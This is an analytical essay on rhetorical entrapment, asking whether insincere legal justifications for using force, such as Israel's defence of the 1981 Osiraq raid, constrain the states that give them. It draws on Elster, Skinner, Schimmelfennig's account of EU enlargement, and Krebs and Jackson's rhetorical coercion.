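# Rhetorical entrapment: whether insincere legal justifications limit the states that give them

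## What does it mean for a state to be bound by a reason it does not believe?

Rhetorical entrapment, a term from international relations, is the position of an actor that cannot oppose a policy without contradicting its own earlier public commitments. In war, the question is whether a government that defends an attack with a legal argument must afterwards act consistently with that argument. The question is hardest when the justification was insincere, meaning that the government's public reason was not the reason it acted on. One school of scholars holds that the government must stay consistent or face consequences for the contradiction. Another holds that legal reasons mostly permit the use of force, and that a government that needs a new reason will find one.

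On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets bombed Osiraq, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was close to completion. No country had openly attacked another's nuclear facilities before, according to Ruys (2018) in *Israel's Airstrike Against Iraq's Osiraq Nuclear Reactor*. Israel reported the raid to the UN Security Council the next day and justified it as self-defense. In its *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), the Israeli government said publicly that the reactor's purpose was to produce atomic bombs, that Israel was the target, and that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against its people.

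Eight days after the raid, at the UN Security Council's *2283rd Meeting* (1981), the Irish delegate, Noel Dorr, asked whether that reason would also let Iraq strike Israel. Israel had struck because Iraq might build a bomb, and many governments believed Israel already had one. Dorr noted that a head of government had already made this argument, and said it was not easy to refute "in terms of strict logic". He also worried that Israel claimed a right to do the same again. All Israel News quotes the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, telling an American television program that the attack would be a precedent for every future Israeli government.

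The same reason could also be used against some future attacks. Israel said it bombed the reactor before it was running because fallout from a later attack would hurt tens of thousands of people in Baghdad, and no Israeli government could contemplate that. Anyone who took this argument seriously could quote it back to Israel if it later planned to bomb a working reactor near a city.

### Three effects of giving a reason

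Arguments about whether such words matter often run together three different effects.

Having to justify an act can lead a government to change it. Israeli planners chose a Sunday, when they expected the 100 to 150 foreign experts at the site to be away, and Israel struck before the reactor was running. Both choices made the raid easier to defend at the UN, though Israel may have made them to spare lives or to limit the quarrel with France. This kind of effect can shape even a state's first attack, when the state has given no earlier reason that the attack could contradict.

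Giving a reason can also limit what the government does afterwards. The reason is now on the record, and opponents can hold the next act up against it. This is the effect that rhetorical entrapment names, and the one over which the two schools mainly disagree. (Jon Elster's phrase "the civilizing force of hypocrisy" takes in both the present act and the later ones.)

Finally, the speaker may come to believe the reason. The Center for Israel Education's *June 7, 1981* traces a "Begin Doctrine" from Osiraq to the Israeli raid that destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007. The planners of the 2007 raid may have agreed with Begin. If so, their consistency did not depend on pressure from an opponent or fear of embarrassment.

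Outsiders may be unable to tell a government that believes its legal justification from one that only fears being caught contradicting it. If both could act with no chance of discovery, only the first would still follow the principle.

### The rules a justification has to fit

The United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organization, limits the grounds on which governments can legally justify using force. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. There are two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorize force under Article 42 if it considers that non-military measures have failed or would fail. Article 51 preserves the right of individual or collective self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures.

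A state that relies on Article 51 of the United Nations Charter must immediately report its actions to the Security Council. Diplomats do this by letter, as the United States did after striking Iran in 2025 and again in 2026. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, describes this as a duty to give the Council a compelling legal justification, but the Charter requires only a report of the measures taken. Governments still use the letter to argue their case, so the duty to report tends to leave a dated official reason on file.

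A state claiming self-defense must then show that force was necessary, because peaceful means would not have met the danger, and proportionate, meaning no greater than the danger required. Both parties accepted these two conditions in *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. If no attack has happened yet, the state must also show that one is imminent. The classic statement of this test comes from a diplomatic exchange over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires the need to act to be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

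D'Alessandra explains that lawyers now read imminence in two ways. An attack is imminent on the temporal reading if it is on its way, and on the contextual reading if the defender has a last window of opportunity to prevent it. Israel's argument that the reactor would soon be too dangerous to bomb resembles the contextual reading.

There is some legal support for anticipatory self-defense (force against an imminent attack), but very little for preventive self-defense (force against a threat that may develop later). Even anticipatory self-defense is contested. The Court in *Nicaragua* expressed no view on it because neither party had raised the issue. Ruys doubts that any customary right to anticipate an attack survived the Charter, but accepts that a state may intercept an attack already in motion.

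Israel presented its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor as anticipatory self-defense. Most governments that addressed the point either considered the raid preventive or rejected both anticipatory and preventive self-defense. Britain saw no instant or overwhelming necessity for the raid, while China and Mexico held that no right of self-defense existed before an armed attack. Israel also weakened its case by saying that Iraq could not have had a bomb before 1985. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid and called on Israel to refrain from such acts in future.

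How far a reason binds a state depends a good deal on where it falls between these categories. A government that defends a strike by pointing to an attack hours away will have trouble using the same argument when the next danger is years off, but one that claims a right to strike at any future danger has ruled out very little for itself. It has also offered the same right to every other state, which is why Dorr thought the Israeli doctrine dangerous "not least to Israel".

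### What would count as evidence of binding

An earlier reason binds a state when the state forgoes an act that it wanted and could carry out, because the act would contradict that reason. If a government refrained from attacking because it had no wish to attack, had no aircraft with the range, or feared retaliation, its restraint does not show that the reason bound it.

Israel's conduct after 1981 shows how hard the test is to apply. For several years the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, pressed Israel to promise not to repeat the raid. On 26 September 1985 an Israeli representative, on the foreign minister's instructions, told the agency's General Conference that Israel would not attack nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" anywhere, including in Iraq. The representative added that the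 agency's inspection system "brings evidence" of peaceful operation. The next day the conference adopted a resolution, *Consequences of the Israeli Military Attack on the Iraqi Nuclear Research Reactor*, in which it noted that Israel had "thereby committed itself".

Delegates debating that resolution disagreed about how far Israel's statements bound it. In the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eightieth Plenary Meeting* (1986), the Finnish delegate, speaking for the Nordic sponsors, treated the statements as a commitment and expected the resolution's principles to raise a very strong political barrier against further attacks. The Syrian delegate thought a letter that Israel had sent three days before the statement of 26 September was worth almost nothing, because it left Israel to decide which facilities were peaceful and described inspections as bringing "evidence" rather than the stronger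 "the evidence". The delegate also objected that the letter came from an official who had told members in May that only the prime minister, the foreign minister and their appointed representatives could state policy on such attacks. The later statement partly answered the complaint about authority but did not remove the other two.

The UN General Assembly sided with the doubters. Later in 1985, its *Resolution 40/6* cited an Israeli cabinet member's threat to strike any new reactor that Iraq built. A year later, in *Resolution 41/12*, it took the view that Israel "has not yet committed itself". So two international bodies could not agree on whether there was a commitment, let alone whether Israel felt bound by it.

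If an Iraqi reactor stood untouched through the years that followed, the undertaking might explain it, but so might American pressure, better Iraqi air defenses, or the lack of a reactor worth the risk. Dorr's 1981 speech has the same problem. He counted at least three occasions since 1945 when a country must have been tempted to strike a rival that was about to acquire nuclear weapons, and had resisted. Respect for the Charter would have produced that restraint, but so would fear of a wider war.

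Israel's 2007 raid on Syria does not settle the matter either. It fits the reason Israel gave in 1981, and it need not contradict the 1985 undertaking, which does not cover a reactor that the government judges to be military. If the state that makes a promise also classifies the target, the promise will rarely prevent an attack that the state badly wants to carry out.

Better evidence would be a record of officials proposing an attack and dropping it because of what their government had said before. Governments usually keep such records secret for decades, and the officials who write them may say they acted on principle when they acted out of fear. Where documents are missing, timing can help. Restraint that begins with a public statement and ends when the government withdraws it is stronger evidence than restraint that was there all along, although something else may have changed at the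 same time.

### Hypocrisy, lying and convenient belief

A government is hypocritical when it professes a standard that it does not apply to its own conduct. It lies when it asserts something it believes to be false in order to deceive. It may also do neither, and sincerely believe a justification that was easy to accept because it was useful. A justification can be true and still be insincere if the government acted for a different reason.

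The Osiraq debate offers possible examples of most of these. According to the United Nations record of 12 June 1981, the Israeli delegate, Yehuda Blum, predicted a "hypocritical parade" of governments that would condemn the raid while knowing that it had made them safer. Dorr took the charge seriously enough to address it near the start of the Irish speech. Israel, for its part, cited a remark by Saddam Hussein as proof that Iraq was building the reactor for use against Israel. Ruys notes that the remark later turned out to have been taken out of context. Someone may have distorted it knowingly, or frightened officials may just as easily have read into it what they expected to find.

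Motive is no easier to establish. Nydell, a scholar whom Ruys discusses, accepts that Israel credibly believed Iraq was seeking a nuclear bomb, but concludes that Israel acted to keep Iraq from gaining political and military power in the future, not to stop an imminent attack. If Nydell is right, Israel did not act for the legal reason it gave, even though it believed many of the facts it cited.

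Theories of entrapment can leave these questions open because the pressure they describe depends on a public statement, a later public act, and an audience able to compare them. Blum applied this kind of pressure to Iraq, which had declared itself at war with Israel and rejected every UN effort at a settlement, yet asked the Security Council for protection when Israel attacked. Blum argued that a state cannot claim the benefits of international law while refusing its duties. That argument does not depend on whether any Iraqi official had ever believed in those duties.

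In *Twisting tongues and twisting arms*, the political scientists Krebs and Jackson (2007) advise scholars to stop asking "unanswerable questions about actors' motives" and to study what actors say, in what contexts and to what audiences. The International Court of Justice was nearly as cautious in *Nicaragua*, where it said it had no authority to ascribe to states legal views that they do not advance themselves. It allowed one inference about belief, that a state's failure to report to the Security Council may be a sign that the state was not itself convinced it was acting in self-defense.

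On Krebs and Jackson's advice, an analyst can ignore whether Israel believed its reason in 1981, but must still ask why Israel held back from some later attack, if it did. The reason bound Israel only if fear of contradiction caused the restraint. This is harder to establish with sincere speakers, since a government that believes its own principle may keep to it out of conviction, so insincere justifications are the more useful cases. If a government that did not believe its argument later turns down an attack that the argument forbids, conviction is not the explanation, unless the government has since come to believe the argument.

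## Why would an insincere argument limit the speaker at all?

If a government doesn't believe its own argument, any restraint the argument places on it has to come from what the government expects to lose by contradicting itself. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster worked out how this might happen by studying two constitutional assemblies, the Federal Convention in Philadelphia in 1787 and the French Constituent Assembly of 1789 to 1791.

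In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (the French version of the 1995 chapter "Strategic Uses of Argument"), Elster (2005) assumes that every delegate is rational and cares only about his own interest or his group's. He wants to see how much principled talk selfishness alone could produce. He admits that the assumption is unrealistic and quotes Tocqueville, who thought politicians rarely acted without conviction because they were good at forming brief convictions that suited the interests of the moment.

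Delegates who disagree can bargain by trading threats and promises, or argue by giving reasons that are supposed to hold for everyone. Elster asks why selfish people would ever argue when they could bargain or call a vote.

### Why selfish speakers give impartial reasons

An impartial reason treats people differently only on grounds that could apply to anyone. In the French assembly, deputies who wanted to deny citizenship to Jews pointed out that Jews did not do military service, a ground that could in principle exclude anybody. Noel Dorr's question about Osiraq similarly tested whether Israel's grounds could apply to any state.

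The test is not demanding. At Philadelphia, some delegates wanted Senate seats allocated by population and others wanted equal seats for every state. Both sides appealed to fairness, the first between individuals and the second between states. Elster remarks elsewhere that wage bargainers have well over a hundred plausible-sounding norms to choose from.

He suggests several motives for using such reasons. A speaker who seems ready to lose rather than give up a principle may get others to yield, so appealing to principle is useful to people with little bargaining power. Public-spirited language also makes it harder for people who lose from a private deal to find out how it affects them. It may win over listeners who have no stake in the outcome, and it can let a defeated opponent save face.

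There may also be a social norm against open appeals to self-interest, with penalties for breaking it. Elster (2012) returned to the early constituent assemblies in *Deliberation and Constitution Making*, first published in 1998. Daniel Naurin's *Taking Transparency Seriously* quotes Elster's 1998 work on the "opprobrium" that such appeals attract in public debate.

Most of these motives also apply to a government explaining an attack to the United Nations. It wants undecided governments to abstain rather than condemn it, and it wants its allies to have a reason they can repeat at home. These motives do not explain why the government could not pick a new principle each time.

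### Two constraints on a convenient principle

In *Alchemies of the Mind*, Elster (1997) argues that people who deceive others or themselves about their motives cannot use just any excuse. It harms them to be seen offering a justification that serves them too blatantly (the imperfection constraint) or justifications that conflict with one another (the consistency constraint). In both cases, the observer may be their own conscience.

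The imperfection constraint affects what a speaker asks for now. If the rich propose a tax cut for all the rich and nobody else, few people will believe that they care about the general good, even if they argue that everyone will eventually benefit. A cut that leaves out some of the rich and includes some poorer taxpayers is easier to defend. The rich therefore do best with an argument that departs from their interest enough to be credible but would still gain them enough to be worth making.

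Elster's example from 1787 is James Madison's defense of a strict property qualification for the Senate. Madison said the rule would protect the people against themselves, not the rich against the people. Elster finds this argument suspicious because it fits the interest of property owners so well. He thinks they might have done better to propose a literacy test. Literacy was correlated with property, but imperfectly, so the test would have let in some poor men and kept out some rich ones. Asking for less than they wanted would have given the owners a reason that other people could believe. Elster thinks hypocrisy civilizes in this way, because the need for a credible disguise changes the policy that the speaker supports.

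The example illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence for it. Elster does not show that Madison was insincere. Madison also objected to restricting Congress to landowners, arguing that men who had bought land on credit often got themselves elected to escape their creditors. The Constitution set no property qualification for senators, but delegates could have had other reasons for leaving it out.

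Some of Elster's other cases suggest that "civilizing" overstates the effect. In the 1920s Yale wanted fewer Jewish students but did not want open quotas, which had just caused a scandal at Harvard. Instead it announced a policy of geographical diversity, which reduced admissions from New York. The policy could help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee and hurt a Protestant from Hoboken, so the disguise changed some individual results, but it still achieved most of what the officials wanted. Legal arguments for war could work similarly, by changing the date or target of an attack that goes ahead regardless.

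The consistency constraint applies after a speaker has given a justification. Elster, in *Explaining Social Behavior*, describes someone who gives little to charity and justifies this by a principle of fairness, since other people give little too. If the others become generous, this person has to give more or admit that fairness was never the reason. Elster thinks that the self-esteem that made the person want a principle also prevents them from switching to a more convenient one later.

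Madison expected public statements to have this effect on politicians. He explained long afterwards that the Constitutional Convention had met in secret because members who committed themselves publicly at the start would have felt that consistency required them to keep their positions. In private, nobody felt obliged to keep an opinion that no longer convinced him. Madison's account is useful because he was a politician himself, although it covers sincere opinions as well as pretended ones.

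In France the public watched and constantly interrupted the debates, and lists of deputies who had opposed radical measures circulated in Paris. Elster finds many cases of parties that could not abandon positions they had first taken for tactical reasons. This comes close to rhetorical entrapment, and the political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig later drew on Elster to explain how states trap one another. But the French deputies were trapped in a contest to sound more radical than their rivals, which Elster does not consider an improvement. He concludes that closed debate would be better than public debate if people argued as much in both, but admits that closed doors encourage them to bargain instead.

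The French deputies also disagreed about whom a past position binds. Nicolas Bergasse thought that the king's power to delay a law would not make the assembly reconsider it, because vanity would keep the deputies from backing down. Pierre-Victor Malouet answered a similar argument by saying that only the people who had written a law would feel such vanity, not the deputies who had merely voted for it. A new government may feel just as little attachment to its predecessor's legal argument.

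Elster considerably weakens the consistency constraint by conceding that speakers need consistency to fool people about their motives, but not to persuade them. A neutral listener may know that a speaker is selfish and still find the argument sound. A state could therefore win votes with one argument this year and an incompatible one the next, as long as each was convincing by itself.

An insincere argument can limit the speaker partly because others may come to believe it. If a state helps persuade others to accept a narrow rule on the use of force, they can apply that rule to the state's next attack, even if they never trusted the state.

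A speaker who pretends to believe an argument may also come to believe it. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster describes a theory of public debate in which people who keep praising the common good eventually come to want it. He calls this a psychological premise, and doubts that people who change their wishes only to match their words have made up their own minds.

### Fitting the project to the words

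The historian Quentin Skinner reached a similar conclusion without relying on the risk of exposure. In *The Foundations of Modern Political Thought* (1978), he argued that even a cynic who wants to look legitimate must describe his conduct in words his audience already uses for conduct it approves of. The cynic can stretch those words, but he cannot make them mean whatever he likes. He therefore has to adjust his project to fit the available moral vocabulary, as well as choose vocabulary that suits the project.

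Skinner's main case is Lord Bolingbroke, who led the opposition to the British prime minister Robert Walpole in the early eighteenth century. Many people then regarded organized opposition as disloyal, so Bolingbroke presented his as patriotism. His party concentrated on attacking the peacetime army and the government's use of paid offices to control Parliament. Skinner argues that it chose these targets because Walpole's own party, the Whigs, had long taught that patriots should resist such things. Even if Bolingbroke believed none of this, his need to look like a patriot helps explain which policies he attacked.

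In Elster's account, an insincere speaker has reason to fear that others will compare what he says now with what he said before. Skinner argues that even a cynic who has made no earlier statements faces a difficulty, because some projects cannot be described in respectable terms. Skinner's argument therefore better explains how a state shapes its first attack than why it forgoes a second.

Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, applied the argument to humanitarian intervention in *Saving Strangers* (2000). India's invasion of East Pakistan in 1971 and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia in 1978 both ended mass killing. But both governments relied mainly on claims of self-defense, because few states accepted humanitarian rescue as a legal ground for war. By the 1990s more states did, and Western governments could defend their operations in northern Iraq and Kosovo in humanitarian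 terms. Wheeler holds that the justifications accepted by a society of states enable some actions and inhibit others.

Wheeler also argues that once a government claims to be rescuing people, its later actions have to fit that claim, whatever its motives were. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, for example, critics could compare every civilian death with the alliance's stated purpose of protecting civilians. Wheeler accepts that an intervention can be humanitarian even if the government had other motives, provided that neither those motives nor its methods undermined the rescue.

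India and Vietnam, however, fit poorly with the view that vocabulary restrains states. Neither had a widely accepted humanitarian justification, but both invaded anyway and gave a different justification. The lack of a legal category had a much clearer effect on their diplomats' statements than on their military action. Interventions that governments abandoned because no available justification applied would be better evidence for the view.

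### A toy model of choosing a reason

Elster's constraints and Skinner's argument leave the speaker some choice of words. A government that knows it may want to attack again can explain the first attack with that in mind. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

A state has used force and must give either a narrow reason, such as an attack that was hours away, or a wider one, such as a right to stop any growing danger. If it gives the wider reason, it loses w = 2 in acceptance now, because fewer governments will go along with it. Later, with probability q, the state will have a chance to carry out an act worth g = 3 to it that only the wider reason covers. If it gave the narrow reason and acts anyway, it loses k for contradicting itself.

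If a state that gave the narrow reason later gets the chance to act against it, it will do so when g is larger than k, and lose k for contradicting itself. When k is larger than g, the state will hold back and lose the g it could have had. Either way, it loses the smaller of g and k. Since the chance to act comes only with probability q, the expected loss from giving the narrow reason is q × min(g, k). The state picks the narrow reason when w is at least as large as that loss.

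| q | k | Expected loss from the narrow reason | Reason the state picks | What it does if the chance comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | Narrow | Holds back |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | Wide | Acts without contradicting itself |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | Narrow | Acts and pays 1 |

The narrow reason binds the state only when q is 0.4 and k is 5. To bind, the penalty for contradiction must exceed the value of the act, and the state must believe, when it chooses its words, that the probability of the act is no more than w divided by g, which is two-thirds with these numbers.

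When q is above two-thirds, no penalty for contradiction, however large, restrains the state. Suppose q is 0.8. If the penalty, k, is 1, the state gives the narrow reason and later acts against it. If k rises past 2.5, the state gives the wide reason instead, which leaves it free to act in the same way.

So a government with foresight can avoid entrapment. The states most likely to want another attack have the most reason to avoid a justification that would forbid it. Entrapment should mainly affect governments that misjudge what they will want later, or that need approval now badly enough to accept the risk. A government that puts q at 0.4 when it is really 0.8 will pick the narrow reason and be bound twice as often as it expected.

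Under Elster's imperfection constraint, a reason broad enough to cover everything a state might want to do is easy to disbelieve, which helps the state's opponents. If disbelief raised w from 2 to 3, the state with q at 0.8 and k at 5 would choose the narrow reason after all and later hold back. Opponents of a state that is likely to strike again may therefore do better to reject its broad claims immediately than to threaten to punish a contradiction later.

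Begin seems to have chosen a broad justification for the Osiraq raid when he claimed that it set a precedent. The Security Council might well have condemned the raid whatever reason Israel gave, so nobody can say how much acceptance Israel lost by making such a broad claim.

The model leaves out several things that could change the result. A state may stretch a narrow reason to cover the new act, which is probably less damaging than openly contradicting it. A leader who expects to leave office soon may not care about a successor's freedom and may therefore give a narrow reason too readily. The successor may then find the reason easier to disown, as Malouet's argument suggests. A government may also not feel the harm of extending a wide right to its rivals until one of them uses it. The model also doesn't determine the size of k, which other researchers have tried to measure.

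### Do lobbyists argue less selfishly in public?

Part of Elster's account can be tested without knowing anyone's motives. If fear of public disapproval makes selfish people sound impartial, they should sound more selfish when the public is not watching.

Naurin made this prediction more precise. He measures publicity by the variety of the audience, so a speech to a thousand like-minded members is less public than one to fifty people who include opponents and independent experts. On his reading of Elster, people already think that selfish behavior in politics is wrong, and publicity makes it damaging to be caught. Even the risk of a leak may have this effect. Naurin doubts, however, that publicity makes people argue in the full sense of trying to change one another's minds, since they may only pretend to.

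Naurin (2007), in *Deliberation behind closed doors*, tested the theory on business lobbyists, whom he considered the people in politics most likely to behave as they would in a market. He compared settings with different degrees of transparency. He interviewed lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm about set scenarios and compared their answers with a sample of formerly confidential lobbying letters.

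In *Backstage behaviour*, Naurin (2007) compared business lobbyists in Sweden and the European Union. He found more support for negotiation theory, which warns that transparency can get in the way of solving problems and drive groups further apart, and concluded that theorists had overrated the good effects of publicity. But he still needed the theory of public debate to explain the lobbyists' behaviour, because they had to adapt to the norms of public debate even behind closed doors.

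These results weaken the claim that an audience is what civilizes speakers, and support rather well the claim that selfish actors need impartial reasons. An official who receives a lobbyist's letter may have to defend the decision to colleagues, and "this would raise our profits" would not help the official do that. Raknes and Ihlen (2020), in *Self-interest in new wrapping*, likewise describe how lobbyists try to merge private interests with appeals to the public interest, which earlier research had identified as a regular part of lobbying campaigns. Publicity is hard to rule out completely as an explanation, since a careful lobbyist may write every letter knowing that it could leak to a newspaper.

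For states and war, the evidence covers only the first step of the argument. Naurin studied how lobbyists present their case, and a company can describe what it wants in public-spirited language without giving any of it up. His results do not show that lobbyists later passed up something they wanted because of what they had said in an earlier letter. A lobbyist also needs an official's approval, while a government with capable armed forces can often attack without anyone's permission.

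### Somebody has to be sincere

If everyone at the United Nations argued only from self-interest, and everyone knew it, nobody would be fooled by legal justifications or shocked by contradictions. Naurin puts the objection as a question: "Why the theatre if no one believed in it?" If speakers are selfish, as Elster assumes, they seem to have no reason to hide it.

Elster accepts the point and answers that some people must be sincere. All the motives he gives for using impartial reasons depend on these people. Speakers can profit from pretending to have principles only if others believe that some people really have them and cannot be sure who. He rejects the sociologist James Coleman's suggestion that the norm against selfish talk comes from self-interest, in that each person gains when everyone else has to follow it. Speakers may follow the norm because they fear punishment, but Elster thinks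 that those who punish must ultimately act for disinterested reasons.

Game theorists have shown that a few players disposed to cooperate can lead many selfish players to behave cooperatively too. Elster suggests that a few impartial people might have a similar effect on an assembly, but he calls this speculation and has no proof of a large effect. He also does not say how many such people it would take.

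When one state accuses another of hypocrisy, the accusation can do damage if some of the people who hear it care about the principle, even though the accuser is often an enemy with selfish reasons. Those people need not be governments, and might be voters, judges, soldiers or officials in the accused state's own ministries. For a time, it might even be enough for the speaker to believe that such people exist.

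Elster's reply does require the audience to be unsure whether the speaker is sincere. If a government has dropped so many principles that no one takes its reasons seriously, dropping another will do it little harm. The consistency constraint should therefore be weakest for the governments with the worst records, unless they are trying to win back some trust.

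## How do opponents use a state's own words against it?

Governments do not always notice their own contradictions, and other people may have to point them out. Schimmelfennig developed a theory of how people do this to explain a decision by the European Union (EU). In the 1990s most EU governments expected to lose from admitting the former communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe, and those countries could not force their way in. Yet in March 1998 the EU opened detailed membership talks with five of them. Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) explains the decision by rhetorical action, the strategic use of norm-based arguments to advance one's own interest.

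### Rhetorical action step by step

Schimmelfennig assumes that governments are weakly socialized. They belong to a community, broadly share its values and want to remain members in good standing. But in a particular negotiation they pursue their material interests, even when these conflict with the community's values.

The community also has a standard of legitimacy, a shared idea of who belongs, what members owe one another and which aims are respectable. A government whose interests fit this standard can present a selfish demand as a matter of principle while giving up little, but one whose interests conflict with it has to justify them some other way.

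The trap works only if the reluctant government has previously declared its support for the standard, sincerely or not. When it later resists a policy that the standard seems to require, its opponents publicly compare the resistance with the declaration. Schimmelfennig calls this shaming. A government that believed in the standard may feel ashamed and change course, and one that never believed in it may still worry about its reputation among the other members. Either way, it stops opposing the policy openly. It has usually not changed its mind, so Schimmelfennig describes the result as silencing the opposition, not persuading it.

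The reluctant government can also argue back. Schimmelfennig says it can play down the community's values, reinterpret them, deny that they apply to the case, or cite other community values that support its position. Elster's consistency constraint limits these evasions, since a government that seems to use principles cynically loses credibility. They also work less well when the standard is clear and its parts agree. On this view, the law on self-defense should trap governments less easily than a clearer rule would, because lawyers disagree about what makes an attack imminent.

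### How the EU came to promise membership

Six of the fifteen EU governments (Austria, Britain, Denmark, Finland, Germany and Sweden) wanted an early and firm commitment to admit the eastern countries. Schimmelfennig calls them the "drivers" and the other nine, which tried to put the decision off, the "brakemen". Before Austria, Finland and Sweden joined in 1995, the brakemen outnumbered the drivers by nine to three.

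Material interests explain most of this division. Germany accounted for 27.4 percent of EU economic output but 41.2 percent of EU exports to the region, while France accounted for 17.8 percent of the output but only 7.4 percent of the exports. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland also risked losing money, because farm subsidies and regional aid took up around 80 percent of the budget and the candidates were poor countries with a lot of farmland. Britain was the exception, since it traded little with the east, and observers generally attributed its enthusiasm to a hope that enlargement would make the union looser.

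The candidates for EU membership had little to bargain with. Most of them did 40 to 65 percent of their trade with the EU, while the whole region made up no more than about 5 percent of the EU's external trade, so closing their markets would have hurt them more than the EU. They could warn that their countries would fall into disorder if the EU kept them out, but their own governments had strong reasons to prevent that. Germany also could not credibly threaten to form a separate bloc with them, because the region accounted for 9 percent of German trade and Germany's EU partners for well over half.

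Schimmelfennig would expect these interests and this balance of power to produce association, meaning trade agreements without membership, and the candidates at first got that. The agreements signed in December 1991 freed trade in industrial goods but made exceptions for farm products, textiles, coal, iron and steel, in which the eastern countries could compete. The agreements recognized membership as the candidates' objective, but not as the Community's. German exporters gained a market and Portuguese textile makers kept their protection, so neither group's government had an obvious reason to reopen the deal.

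Eighteen months later, at a summit in Copenhagen in June 1993, the same governments agreed that the associated countries "shall become members". Schimmelfennig argues that their earlier statements had left them no respectable way to refuse. The Community's founding treaty invited the other peoples of Europe to join and allowed any European state to apply. Repeating this during the Cold War had carried no risk, because the communist countries were not going to apply. In December 1989 the Community's leaders declared that they still aimed to overcome the divisions of Europe, and the new eastern governments treated this as a promise of membership.

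The eastern governments also cited precedents. The Community had put a membership clause into its agreements with Greece and Turkey in the early 1960s, and it had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons despite economic difficulties. Supporters inside the Community also criticized its inconsistency. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said in 1990 that the Community could not call these countries part of Europe and then be too exclusive to admit them. Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, complained of governments that made fine speeches on Sunday "with a sob" in their voices and opposed trade concessions on Monday.

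The brakemen could not reject the principle of a united, democratic Europe, since their own membership was based on it. Instead they appealed to a competing principle, deeper integration, and argued that admitting more countries might prevent it. This was a fair answer to Britain, but Germany and the Commission had wanted both enlargement and deeper integration from the start. The brakemen could question the democratic record of the Slovak or Romanian government, but hardly that of Václav Havel or Lech Wałęsa. They could also say, correctly, that the candidates were not ready. The drivers agreed and asked only for a commitment to admit them eventually.

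That request was hard to refuse because it required little of governments at the time. The drivers kept proposing steps that were small or carried no immediate obligation, and each step a government accepted made it more embarrassing to reject the next. The Commission exceeded its instructions by writing a reference to accession into the draft association agreements, and no member state formally objected. The brakemen turned to bargaining over trade and budget reform, where they could still recover some of their expected losses. One observer of several summits noticed that leaders barely discussed accession itself but had great difficulty agreeing on minor trade concessions.

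The best evidence that embarrassment mattered comes from France. Hubert Védrine, an adviser to President François Mitterrand, wrote in his memoirs that Mitterrand felt he was in a morally awkward position while he resisted German and eastern pressure. In 1991 France signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland that supported their hopes of joining the European Community, but it kept obstructing any commitment by the Community as a whole. The Hungarian prime minister, József Antall, then announced, "I have confidence in the French President's word."

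Most of the other evidence is indirect. Schimmelfennig admits that he cannot show directly that concern for credibility produced the decision. His theory predicts that the brakemen would stay silent, so he has to treat their silence as evidence. But they may have kept quiet because the promise would require nothing of them for years and each could still veto the final treaty. He accepts that the distant date made it easier for them to consent. Still, all ten associated countries had joined by 2007, so the commitment survived long after it had become a burden.

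### Leaving the opponent without a reply

In Schimmelfennig's account, rhetorical entrapment works only on governments that care at least a little about being good members of their community. Krebs and Jackson, who advised scholars to stop asking about motives, describe a more general process, which they call rhetorical coercion. A claimant wins a dispute by leaving the opponent no reply that the audience would accept. The opponent need not feel shame or change its mind.

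Their model has three parties: a claimant who demands something, an opponent who resists, and a public that both need. The claimant's argument has two parts. The frame sets out the kind of issue at stake and the principle that governs it, and the implications are the policies that are supposed to follow. The opponent can accept or reject each part, which gives four outcomes.

The table illustrates them with an invented case. A government once said it would use force only against an imminent attack, and critics now quote this to stop it from bombing a weapons plant that is years from completion.

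| Frame: force requires an imminent attack | Implication: the raid must not go ahead | Outcome | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | The claimant gets the policy and the principle | Agrees that no attack is imminent and calls off the raid |
| Accepts | Rejects | The two sides dispute how a shared principle applies | Insists that the danger is imminent and bombs the plant |
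| Rejects | Accepts | The claimant gets the policy but not the principle | Claims a right to strike earlier, but calls off the raid for other reasons |
| Rejects | Rejects | The two sides share neither principle nor policy | Claims a right to strike earlier and uses it |

Rhetorical coercion belongs in the top row, where the opponent gives in on both points because it has no replies left. An outside observer would see the same result if the opponent had honestly changed its mind. In the second row, the government stretches the word "imminent", which is a case of reinterpretation, one of the evasions Schimmelfennig lists.

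Krebs and Jackson argue that rhetorical coercion works only if there is a public whose reaction matters to the opponent, and if that public accepts few enough arguments for the claimant to block them all. Like Skinner's cynics, the claimant has to build on ideas the audience already holds, because it can't expect the audience to enforce a principle it has just invented.

One example is the Druze, a small Arabic-speaking religious minority in Israel. Israel has conscripted Druze men since 1956 but does not conscript its Muslim and Christian Arab citizens. Jewish politicians had long treated military service as the mark of a full citizen. Druze leaders replied that the Druze served too, and that equal duties should bring equal rights. An official who rejected this argument would have contradicted the state's own idea of citizenship, and nobody could deny that Druze soldiers fought in Israel's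 wars. The Druze gradually won concessions that other Arab citizens did not. When Muslim and Christian Arabs asked for equality simply as citizens, officials could answer that these groups did not serve.

The comparison between the two groups is useful because it shows the same governments responding differently to different arguments. But Israeli governments also wanted to keep the Druze loyal and separate from other Arabs, and might have rewarded them whatever they had said. The argument from service has also failed at times. In 2018 Israel passed a law defining itself as the nation-state of the Jewish people, and tens of thousands joined a Druze-led protest in Tel Aviv. The government praised Druze soldiers and accepted that their service deserved reward, but it offered the community other benefits instead of changing the law.

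Krebs and Jackson conclude that rhetorical coercion is weaker between states than within them, and that the audience able to punish a government is usually domestic. Foreign governments share fewer assumptions about what counts as a good argument, and many have no practical way to punish a powerful state.

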